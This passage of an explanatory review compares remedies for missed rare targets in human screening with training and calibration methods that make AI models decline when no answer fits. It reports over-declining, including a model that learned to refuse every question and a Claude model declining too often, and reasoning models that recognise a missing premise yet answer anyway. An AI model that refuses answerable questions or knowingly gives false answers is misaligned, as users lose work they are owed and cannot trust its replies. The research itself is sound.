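| A second reader | depends on how readers settle disagreements | more evidence per case | in use, but tested mostly on volunteers |
| Choosing better searchers | no increase | sensitivity | no |

### Bursts of frequent targets

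In their 2007 baggage experiments, Wolfe's team tried seven manipulations, including slowing people down, having two people search together, and adding other, more common targets. According to Peltier and Becker's *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), the only one that helped people find rare targets was a burst of frequent targets with feedback.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people practised on 300 images, half of which held a target, and then searched 1,000 images without feedback. Only 2% of those 1,000 held a target. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted the search, and in the bursts half of the images held a target and people learned whether they had been right. They then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones. But they also raised more false alarms,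 and their ability to tell images with a target from those without (d') stayed about the same.

The bursts contained ten times as many targets as the rest of the search (200 compared with 20) and increased the number of images by 40%.

Common targets of another kind helped people find a rare target only if they resembled it. People looking for any tool found more of a rare tool when another tool appeared often, so the bursts were not quite the only success of 2007. But a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%, so having something to report most of the time was not enough.

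Researchers later tried bursts on cytologists and on newly trained airport officers. In both groups the criterion fell during the burst and stayed lower in the rare-target search that followed. Sensitivity also rose, which had not happened with the volunteers. Chen and Howe suggest that rarity had lowered sensitivity on the professionals' images and that the burst reversed this loss. Practice may also have contributed to the airport officers' gain in sensitivity.

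It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. Chen and Howe put it at a few dozen trials, whereas in Wolfe's skin-lesion data the influence of one block lasted throughout the next. The duration matters for a version of the idea that takes less time, which Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* calls a "booster shot". People briefly searched for common targets, with good feedback, before looking for rare ones, and this protected them against misses for a while. A radiologist might warm up this way before a screening session, though the article presents this as an experiment still to be done.

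### Fake threats and catch trials

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, in which software adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After spotting it, the screener sees a message that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

The system is mainly for training and monitoring, but it also makes threats appear more common to screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, and because the performance data are classified, outsiders can't check how much the system helps or how it affects false alarms.

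It is also unclear how often fake threats need to be inserted. Putting one in every 100 bags would make threats far more common than real guns are, but laboratory volunteers missed 30% of tools at that same prevalence. Those results suggest that a system inserting threats this rarely would leave most of the problem in place.

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settles any disagreement. Chen and Howe tested whether one reader could do better than two if the time saved went to catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a tumour and come with feedback. Their participants, mostly students, searched simulated images. The catch trials raised tumour prevalence from 4% to 44%, which takes about 71 extra images for every 100 ordinary ones.

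In the first experiment, the target was a faint T on a noisy background. Resampling the data gave odds of 9 to 1 that people found more targets with catch trials than with double reading, and 6 to 1 that they also raised more false alarms. The odds that sensitivity was higher were only about 3 to 1. In the second experiment, the target was a fuzzy disc that looked more like a malignant tumour. False alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with double reading. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

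Each experiment had only seven pairs of readers, so a modest gain in sensitivity could have been missed. The comparison was also demanding, and it doesn't show that catch trials are useless. A single reader who saw them probably found more targets than two readers who didn't, although up to two reviewers then checked each target that the single reader reported. But any such gain came with extra false alarms.

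### Probe trials

The most detailed study of inserted targets is *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, in which Becker, Rodriguez, Montalvo and Peltier (2026) ran four experiments on students. A probe is a trial with a known target, inserted at random among the ordinary trials. After the student answered, a red circle marked the target for three seconds.

In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among 11 or 12 lopsided Ls. Each student searched 250 displays with 10% prevalence and no feedback, and another 250 with 50 extra trials added, in an order that varied between students. About half of the students got the extra trials as scattered probes, and the others got them in one burst in the middle, with a target in half of the burst's displays. Both arrangements helped students find more of the ordinary targets, and neither detectably raised false alarms, which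 stayed below 2.2%. Students also took about a quarter of a second longer to answer "absent", which is consistent with a more thorough search.

The second experiment tested whether probes help people find targets that the probes don't contain. In it, 160 students looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Without probes, each target appeared in 10% of displays. The researchers then added 50 probes to 150 ordinary trials and varied how many probes showed each target. The prevalences in the table follow from that design. The gains are differences in detection rate, divided by how much those differences varied between students.

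| Share of probes showing the letter | The letter's prevalence, probes included | Gain in detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

The figure for 50% is somewhat inflated because it averages over both letters and so varies less between students. A letter that never appeared in the probes showed no gain (its small loss could be chance), even though the probes raised the share of displays with some target from 20% to 40%. As with the gun and the water bottle, performance depended on how often people encountered that particular target.

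In the third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students while 80% of the probes showed one letter and 20% the other. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets that students missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for about 70% of the improvement. By subtraction, the share they looked at but still missed fell from about 14% to 12%, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

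Probes changed which items students looked at, but did not make them look at more before answering "absent" (16.8 of the 24, compared with 16.5 without probes). In displays without a target, their first dozen or so glances went disproportionately to letters that resembled the frequently probed target, such as Qs when most probes showed an O. When that target was present, they found it after looking at fewer items. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes guide attention towards the features of the probed target, and do not make people accept weaker evidence once they are looking at an item.

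That conclusion depends heavily on the eye tracking, because the error rates can't confirm or refute it. False alarms were so rare that the researchers could not calculate d' or c. In the fourth experiment, detection rose from 69% to 74%. If the false-alarm rate was 1%, a shift in criterion alone could have produced that gain while raising false alarms only to about 1.5%, less than one extra error per student. The eye-tracking experiment had 32 students, so it might also have missed a small change in how readily people recognised a target.

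The fourth experiment tested whether probes need feedback to work. About half of the 81 students got no feedback, so they could not tell a probe from an ordinary trial. Across both groups, detection of the frequently probed letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the benefit did not reliably depend on feedback. Becker and colleagues infer that probes work by making a target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because without it people miss about 30% of the probes and learn nothing from the ones they miss.

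They add that students with feedback were more accurate overall (75.1% versus 68.0%). But the gap did not differ reliably in the part of the experiment where neither group got feedback, so the feedback group may have been better searchers to begin with.

### False feedback, pledges and rewards

If people adjust to the errors they think they are making, false feedback about those errors should shift their criterion for reporting a target. Schwark and colleagues tested this in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012) by telling people they had missed a target in 20% of the displays that contained none. These people found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms.

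Schwark and colleagues think searchers try to make about as many misses as false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 displays hold a target and an observer has a d' of 2. The two errors are equally frequent at a criterion of c = 1.25, where the observer makes 12 of each and so misses 60% of the targets. If the experimenter adds invented misses to the count, the observer can restore the balance only by reporting targets more readily.

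Their volunteers also earned and lost points, which could have contributed. Kunar and colleagues removed the points and used 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancerous mass pasted in. Their 60 volunteers, none with medical training, could correct a mistaken key press, as in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing around 40%. Another group read that they were missing around 16%, and a third got no feedback.

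The volunteers who thought they were doing badly missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than the other groups. Their criterion fell by about two standard deviations relative to the group that got no feedback, while sensitivity did not detectably change. Praise had no effect on errors. The criticised group also reported the least effort and motivation, which suggests that they found more cancers because they became more willing to report them, although they did take longer before answering "absent".

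Kunar and colleagues then tried to prevent the extra false alarms by telling volunteers they were making too many misses and too many false alarms. This was worse than no feedback, because false alarms still rose and misses no longer reliably fell.

Three more of their experiments used honest methods, each with two groups of 20. In a letter search, one group read that finding rare targets mattered and signed a pledge to do their best. They missed fewer targets and had higher sensitivity than the other group, which read and signed nothing, so either the explanation or the pledge could be responsible. The same pledge made no difference with mammograms, perhaps because people looking for cancer already want to do well.

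A longer passage did help with mammograms. Volunteers read that wrong diagnoses cause needless procedures and delay treatment, and that the research might save lives. They missed fewer cancers than volunteers who read a neutral description, and their false alarms did not detectably rise. Their criterion was also lower, but the evidence for that shift was weak. Radiologists already know what these volunteers were told, so a reminder would probably help them less.

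Rewards change how much people lose by each kind of error, and the formula for the best criterion gives the size of reward needed. To offset a prevalence of 2%, people must lose 49 times as much by a miss as by a false alarm. At three cases in 1,000, the ratio rises to 332. In the experiments by Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona, larger rewards for finding rare targets restored detection, but Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, cite two studies with contrary results.

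Hadjipanayi and colleagues ran their own experiments online, with 36 people in each. Participants kept three possible targets in mind and searched under time pressure, earning points towards a £25 lottery. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Prevalence still affected performance more than reward did, but the stakes were small, and a larger bonus might have had more effect.

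### Changing the task

One remedy removed the low-prevalence effect entirely. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues (2022) stopped asking people whether a target was present and instead asked them, on every trial, to pick the item that looked most like the target. In three experiments with 40 to 44 adults each, there was a strong low-prevalence effect with the usual instructions and none with the new ones. Airports could not use this method, because screeners would have to pick an item from every bag.

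People can evidently find a rare target when they are required to pick something in every display. But this requirement prevents them from answering that no target is present, so they also pick something in every display without one, which is nearly all displays at low prevalence.

Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect by having people first pick the item most like the target and then decide whether it was the target. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect reappeared in that decision. This is further evidence that early quitting isn't the whole explanation, since people had already chosen a candidate before rarity affected their answer.

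Attempts to make people search more carefully have mostly failed:

- **Delays.** Making people wait before they could answer did not eliminate the effect, although Chen and Howe note that it can remove accidental key presses in easy searches.
- **Showing what they had missed.** Some researchers used an eye tracker to show people, during the search, which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. People searched no more thoroughly and the effect was no smaller.
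- **Being watched.** Filming people improved their detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets.
- **Splitting the display.** Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, divided the items into two sets, spread over space or time. In some versions half of the items appeared a second before the rest. People still missed the rare targets.

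Splitting the list of targets between people may work better than splitting the display. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe a study by Menneer and colleagues in which observers who divided the target types among themselves missed fewer rare targets than observers who each searched for every type at once. An airport that did this would need several people to view each bag.

Warnings are the easiest remedy to use, but they have worked poorly. Fleck and Mitroff told volunteers not to answer "absent" automatically, yet the volunteers still missed almost a third of the rarest tools. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations formed from experience affect search differently from those given in instructions. A warning about rarity could even backfire, since telling people that a target is rare can make them more reluctant to report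 it. The passage that helped with mammograms stressed the harm done by errors.

### A second reader

A second reader adds new evidence, so in principle this remedy can improve discrimination as well as move the criterion. Suppose two readers each miss 30% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, and their errors are independent. If the service recalls every woman flagged by either reader, it misses 9% of cancers, and false alarms rise to just under 10%. Treated as a single observer, the pair has a d' of 2.6, compared with 2.2 for each reader alone, and c falls from 0.56 to about zero.

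But readers tend to miss the same cancers, and the more their errors overlap, the less the second reader adds. *Errors in visual search* suggests that the overlap depends on how visible the target is. Misses of clearly visible targets looked almost completely random, so another person has a good chance of catching them. People were more likely to miss hard-to-see targets consistently, and drawing attention to these targets reduced those misses somewhat.

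Experiments on double reading have produced conflicting results, and researchers disagree about what one of them showed. In a laboratory mammogram task in 2021, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found that untrained volunteers missed fewer cancers when two of them searched each image. Kunar and colleagues say the 2007 baggage study also showed a benefit, but Chen and Howe cite it as evidence against double reading, because two observers together missed no fewer targets than the better of the two did alone. If that is right, a screening service could do as well by identifying its better readers and having them read alone.

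Software can also act as a second reader by marking suspicious areas for a person to check. Kunar and colleagues report that accurate marks reduce the low-prevalence effect. But when the software is wrong, people rely on it too much and miss more cancers.

### Choosing and training searchers

People differ widely in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the targets and eight found all of them. They therefore looked for quick tests to identify good searchers before hiring them. They had 141 students search for a T among Ls at 10% and 50% prevalence, and measured their visual memory, vigilance, control of attention and personality.

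Five measures together accounted for more than half of the variation in how well students found rare targets. The best predictor was how well they found common targets, which had a correlation of 0.67 with success on rare ones and alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. The other four (visual memory, vigilance, control of attention and introversion) were each only weakly related to success. An employer could therefore predict performance almost as well with just a search of about 50 displays in which targets are common.

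The measures predicted more hits without more false alarms, so they seem to select for sensitivity. Students who took longer to answer "absent" also tended to be more accurate on rare targets (a correlation of 0.79), so choosing the most accurate searchers would mean longer queues. The students did all the tests within one study, on simple letters, and nobody has shown that the same scores predict who will find weapons or tumours after years on the job.

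Training can also improve sensitivity. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes teaching novices to recognise 14 categories of permitted items instead of weapons. Across four experiments, the novices could search simulated baggage effectively by ruling out safe items. This approach is attractive when threats are rare and varied, because trainees can practise on the harmless objects found in every bag.

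### The limits of deceiving screeners

False feedback works only as long as people believe it. Kunar and colleagues chose plausible figures but did not ask the volunteers whether they believed them, and the researchers don't know whether larger exaggerations would work. A radiologist who reads images for years has more chances than a volunteer to notice that the figures are wrong. If an employer were caught lying about errors, readers would also trust its honest feedback less, and threat image projection depends on honest feedback. The gain hardly justifies the deception, since false feedback mostly lowers readers' criterion for flagging a case, and a service could seek the same effect by openly telling them to flag more cases.

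Inserting targets doesn't require deceiving the screeners. Chen and Howe told their participants about the catch trials, reasoning that a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. The participants' criterion still shifted. Airport screeners learn that a projected threat was fake as soon as they report it. In Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's mammography study, the radiologists had agreed to the added cases.

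The greater difficulty is the number of cases needed, since the 100 in that study were too few to change prevalence much. If 3.5 in every 1,000 women have cancer, raising prevalence to 10% would take about 107 extra cancers per 1,000 real mammograms, and raising it to 25%, as in the first probe experiment, would take about 330. Radiologists would have to read these extra images on top of their patients' own, and the clinic would have to remove each extra image before anyone acted on it.

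The inserted cases, or probes, must also resemble the real ones. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, probes did not make a target easier to find if it never appeared among them. They doubt that airports could run frequent probes covering every kind of threat, but leave open whether a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might prepare people for weapons in general.

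## Which remedies work for AI systems?

Engineers can raise a model's estimate that nothing fits by an exact amount, which nobody can do with a baggage screener. If no-answer cases were too rare in training, this adjustment could undo the resulting reluctance to decline without retraining the model. Developers can also change what training rewards, or interrupt a model while it reasons. All of these methods can make models decline more often, but they usually also make models decline in some cases where an answer does fit. Several studies report only part of this side effect.

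### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Suppose a model states a probability that none of the options is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "none" are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds that a question has no answer. If no-answer cases become more common but are otherwise the same, only the second factor changes. With L(p) standing for the log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], the correction is therefore

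corrected log-odds = stated log-odds + L(new share) − L(training share)

For example, a model might be trained on data where 1% of questions have no answer, then used where 20% have none. The log-odds are −1.39 for 20% and −4.60 for 1%, so the correction adds 3.21. If the model assigns "none" a 10% chance, the log-odds are −2.20. Adding 3.21 gives 1.01, which is a 73% chance. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the model should decline whenever its uncorrected estimate for "none" is above about 4%, instead of 50%.

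For a model with d' = 2, this lowers c from 2.30 to 0.69. If 200 of 1,000 questions have no answer, false answers fall from 181 to 76, while wrongly declined questions rise from almost none to 36. As *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes, this kind of correction doesn't change how well a classifier tells the cases apart. If the engineers are mistaken and the share is still 1%, the model will wrongly decline about 45 questions in 1,000 to catch five more no-answer cases.

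In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker tested the correction on a small neural network trained on artificial data with two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of new cases, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. They also showed how to estimate the new share without labels, by correcting every case using a guessed share, averaging the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeating. The resulting estimate was 14.7% rather than the true 10%, but using it still raised accuracy to 93.6%.

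The correction assumes that the stated probabilities are accurate, that the no-answer cases are of the same kind as before, and that someone knows or can estimate their old and new shares. These conditions often don't hold for language models.

Companies usually keep the training share secret, and a model may never have trained on the task. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) therefore used a model's average prediction on unlabelled examples instead. They tested Jev, one of the decision models in Munot's study, on five sets of texts while varying how common each label was. The correction narrowed the gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, where the gap had been widest. It made no reliable difference on the other three sets, and adjusting the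 probabilities with labelled examples helped far more. The right label was always on the list, so the results might differ for "none".

Correcting for a model's average prediction can also introduce errors. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that removes a model's preference for certain positions in a list by partly dividing out its average probability for each position. This lowers accuracy when the right answer is in some positions far more often than in others. If "none" always came last and was right 1% of the time, a model that gave it 1% on average would need no correction, but the method would still greatly raise the probability of "none".

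Such a correction also can't make a model choose an option it treats as impossible. The video models tested by Wang and colleagues usually gave "none" a probability close to zero when they chose a wrong option. Adding 3.21 to the log-odds raises a stated probability of 0.1% to only 2.4%. If training used obvious mismatches but users' questions involve near misses, the likelihood ratio changes too, and the corrected probabilities will be wrong.

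### Silence as a no-answer case

Speech recognition offers a close test of the correction on a "nothing here" output. A recording without speech is a no-answer case, so its correct transcript is empty. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Null Token Knows* that the small version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper wrote words for 92% of 300 such clips.

Researchers retrained the part of Whisper that scores ending the transcript, with the share of non-speech clips set at seven levels between 10% and 90%. According to the formula, the score's margin over other outputs should rise by 1 for each unit increase in the log-odds of a non-speech clip. Across six sizes of Whisper, it rose by 1.29 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.65. Raising the share of no-answer cases in training therefore raises this margin, as expected, but the amount varied too much between model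 sizes to serve as a fixed rule.

The researchers also tried adding 5 to the score without retraining it. Invented words fell from 32.5 to 10.1 per minute of non-speech, but lost words rose from 1.6 to 17.6 per minute of speech. In a recording with equal amounts of both, this change is an improvement if losing a word is as bad as inventing one, but not if it is twice as bad. Retraining the score cut invented words further, to 4.3 per minute, but raised lost words to 33.0. The retrained version produced no transcript for 8% of clean speech clips, 43% of noisy ones and 39% of accented ones, so reducing invented words this way would harm some speakers far more than others.

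A separate speech detector did better than adding a constant. On the clips the researchers used to develop their methods, the detector let through 1.3% of the non-speech clips while rejecting at most 10% of the speech. With the added constant, Whisper wrote words for 24.3% of the non-speech clips and wrote nothing for 7.4% of the speech clips.

### Scoring declined answers separately

To make guessing risky, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. More generally, if declining earns r, answering pays better when

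p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r) / 2

where p is the chance that the answer is right. They tried four values of r on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered factual questions with the help of retrieved documents.

| Points for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
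| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The study doesn't report over-declining, but the drop in right answers gives a rough idea of it. Raising r from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced right ones by 3.7 percentage points. Raising r further to 0.5 removed more right answers (6.1 points) than wrong ones (3.6 points). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also supports moderate rewards for declining, which hurt performance least in larger models.

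The same three-way reward can teach a model to decline every question. This kind of training compares several replies to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that early in training many groups contained only wrong and declined replies, so the declined replies always scored highest and were strengthened. In one of their runs, the model soon declined every question. All its replies then earned the same score, so it stopped learning.

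Their own method, KARL, rewards declining to answer only when none of the model's sampled replies to a question is right, and penalises it otherwise. For half of the training questions in the first stage, the model earns points only for right answers. The table shows results for the same Llama model answering factual questions without documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
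| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Points for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Gao and colleagues stress that KARL was 4 points more accurate than the untrained model. But it was almost 14 points less accurate than a model trained only for right answers.

When the entire first stage rewarded only right answers, the model stopped declining to answer. The second stage never restored this behaviour because there were no declined replies left to reward. The same obstacle may have affected Shi and colleagues' models when 1% of the problems were unanswerable.

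The questions in these two studies had reference answers, so the results mainly concern gaps in a model's knowledge. Recognising that a question has no right answer, or that a list doesn't contain one, is a different skill, and rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" may not teach it.

### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

A model can earn points for declining to answer without detecting what is wrong with a question. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) therefore also rewarded explanations. One of its problems gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y, but never defines y. A model that replies "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies the missing definition. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" loses 1 point.

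They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate about 4,600 sample replies, then used reinforcement learning on a set of questions, about 30% of which had no answer. In the table, d' and c follow from the two rates of declining to answer.

| Version | Declined in no-answer cases | Over-declined | Right when answerable | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% | −0.4 | 1.1 |
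| Original with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Imitation only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Imitation only, with more samples | 78.4% | 24.1% | 47.1% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for over-declining | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Abstain-R1, no unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% | 0.9 | 2.1 |

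The rise from 9.4% to 68.1% is large, and over-declining increased by less than two points. But the original model is a weak baseline because it declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them a no-answer case, achieved most of the same rise without any training.

Removing the penalty for over-declining changed the criterion but not sensitivity, much as a change in rewards should. Abstain-R1 was about 10 points less accurate than the version trained on no unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues consider Abstain-R1 the best compromise. It solved more problems than the version that imitated more samples, though that version was slightly better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

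Rewarding the explanation had a fairly small effect. Without that reward, the model declined in 64.5% of no-answer cases and over-declined 17.2% of the time, which again gives a d' of 1.3. It explained the problem correctly in 50.2% of no-answer cases, compared with 55.1% for Abstain-R1. Much of the improvement did not carry over to a separate test of multiple-choice questions, where Abstain-R1 declined in 40.1% of no-answer cases, up from 30.0%.

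### Training at the point where evidence becomes sufficient

To answer where a film's director was born, a system needs to know who directed the film and where that person was born. A passage that gives only the first fact is a near-miss case. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) paired each of 2,400 questions with four contexts: one that was unrelated or nearly so, one with part of the evidence, one with just enough, and one with extra material added. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to decline to answer when given either of the first two contexts and to answer when given either of the others. An additional term in the training objective pushed the model's scores for partial and sufficient evidence apart.

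| Training | False answers in no-answer cases | Over-declined | Word overlap with right answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient contexts only | 77.8% | 0.0% | 0.660 |
| All four contexts, with a token for declining | 10.1% | 23.6% | 0.590 |
| All four contexts, with the step emphasised | 9.5% | 23.4% | 0.584 |

Nearly all of the reduction in false answers came from including contexts that lacked the answer. Emphasising the step reduced them by another 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance in an experiment with one model and one training run. With or without the emphasis, the model declined almost a quarter of the questions it had enough evidence to answer.

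### Interrupting the reasoning

Some reasoning models identify a missing premise partway through their working and then answer anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interrupted five reasoning models at intervals as they worked on unanswerable mathematics problems, and asked for an answer and an explanation. The models often explained correctly why a problem had no answer, even when their final reply did not say so. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could also separate answerable from unanswerable problems, with over 80% accuracy in most models by the end of the reasoning.

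When that classifier flags a problem as probably unanswerable, the researchers' software inserts a warning that information may be missing, tells the model not to guess, and cuts the reasoning short. This raised the share of unanswerable problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B correctly declined from 21% to 74%. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 69.7% to 67.3%, and no other model lost more than that. The study doesn't report how often models declined answerable problems, which accuracy captures only in part.

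The headline figure also overstates the effect on false answers. Before the intervention, the model gave false answers to 25% of the unanswerable problems and ran out of space without reaching a conclusion on another 54%. Afterwards the figures were 15% and 11%, so most of the gain came from ending fruitless reasoning. The warning was necessary to reduce false answers, which rose to 35% when the researchers cut the reasoning short without it.

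### How the human remedies compare

Researchers have tested some parallels with human screening separately on people and on models. Others are only analogies.

| Remedy for people | Closest remedy for models | Status of the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of frequent targets, probes | more no-answer cases in training or in the prompt | tested separately on each |
| Warnings | instructions about declining | tested separately on each |
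| Rewards, false feedback | different scoring in training | tested separately on each |
| A second reader | votes among several replies or models | partly tested |
| Picking the item most like the target | answering first, then looking for a match | analogy |
| Showing people where they haven't looked | interrupting the reasoning | analogy |
| None | correcting for a change in prevalence | – |

Of the remedies used with people, bursts and probes have the closest parallel in AI systems. In both people and models, the content of the extra cases matters as well as their number. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the probes. Similarly, near-miss cases helped a tool-calling model, but removing tools from office tasks had not. Extra cases are more practical for models because they take up computing time instead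 of a radiologist's time. An example in the prompt is more like a burst just before a shift. In a pilot study, Liang and colleagues found that a single no-answer example made models start declining and explaining why.

**Warnings** have worked better on models than on screeners, perhaps because screeners already know that a bag may hold a weapon, whereas a model may have had no sign that a list can lack a right answer. That may be why only one of the two instructions that Kim and Jung compared helped much, although both came with a line naming ABSTAIN as a permitted reply. But a warning that helps one model can make another decline too often, as the detailed instructions did with Claude Opus 4.7.

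**Rewards** changed behaviour in both groups, but developers can go further than employers. Hadjipanayi and colleagues could offer their volunteers only modest prizes, while a developer can penalise a false answer 50 times as heavily as a declined one. Kunar and colleagues used deception to make one kind of error weigh more than it otherwise would, and a developer can do this openly. A heavier penalty for false answers has a similar result, mainly moving the criterion.

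The nearest test of a **second reader** in these studies used one model several times. Wei and colleagues sampled many replies to each question and kept the most common one. With more samples, the untrained Llama model gave fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and it declined more often. After training for accuracy alone, the model almost never declined however many samples they took, and wrong answers fell little or even became more common than in the untrained model. Replies from the same model probably share many mistakes, which limits the benefit of voting. Wei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues that used several different models to identify gaps in knowledge. How often such a group wrongly declined would depend on the voting rule. If each of three models independently declined 5% of the questions it should answer, and one vote were enough to decline, together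 they would decline 14% of those questions.

**Picking the item most like the target** removed the low-prevalence effect in people, but a model that picks the closest option when none is right makes the error we want to prevent. Separating the search for a candidate from the decision to accept it might still help models. A model could answer before it sees the options, then check whether its answer is among them. In people, the low-prevalence effect returned at that second step, and GPT-5-mini also failed there when it calculated 1.582 and chose 1.618. A simple program could do the check for numbers. For diagnoses or passages of text, a person or model would have to judge whether two phrasings mean the same thing, and a strict judge would reject right options along with wrong ones.

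**Interrupting the reasoning** relies on a classifier that uses evidence already present in the model's activity. This differs from a similar remedy tested in people, in which an eye tracker showed them the parts of a display they had not yet looked at. That remedy did not help, but it pointed people to places where they had no evidence yet. A closer human equivalent would be an alarm that sounds when a radiologist has looked at a suspicious spot and is about to call the scan clear.
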